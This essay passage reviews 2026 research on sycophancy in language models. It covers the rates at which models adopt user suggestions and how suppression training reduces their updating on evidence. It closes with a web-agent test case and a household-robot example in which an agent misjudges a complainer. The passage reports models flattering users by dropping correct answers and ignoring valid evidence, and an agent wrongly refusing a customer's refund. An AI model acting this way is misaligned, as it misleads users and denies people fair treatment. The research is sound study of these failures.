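Experiments with language models suggest that the risk is real. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models would change their answers when a user, or a source described as reliable, suggested a different one. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and the reliable source's 27 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the evidence from the reliable source. Instructions that made models less willing to follow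 users also made them less willing to follow reliable sources.

Training can have the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence. On a fact-checking task, the trained model gave way 32.9 percentage points less often. But when it was wrong and received evidence for the right answer, it also corrected itself about 50 points less often. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because on questions about obscure facts the same training made the model give way 41.9 points less often and slightly improved its use of evidence. Training both to resist unsupported objections and to accept evidence removed the trade-off on three of four datasets for Llama, but on only one of four for Qwen3-8B.

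Evidence from users may need extra protection. Before this training, all four models that Ma and colleagues tested corrected themselves less often, on average, when the same evidence came as the user's own claim rather than as a reference note. Llama 3.1 8B corrected itself 60.7 percent of the time with the note and 53.9 percent with the user's claim. An owner who says "the motor is loud, I can hear it through the wall" is giving evidence as well as complaining, and a robot trained to resist pressure could miss that evidence.

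A record of past complaints can mislead the robot too. One test case in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) involves a customer who has complained four times about receiving the wrong item and looks like a serial complainer. Internal notes show that a warehouse worker made all four mistakes, so the correct response is to refund the customer and apologize. An agent that looked only at the customer's record would hold the company's errors against the customer and refuse the refund. A household robot could make the same mistake if its owner complained every morning and it concluded from the number of complaints that the owner was difficult, before checking how loud its motor was.
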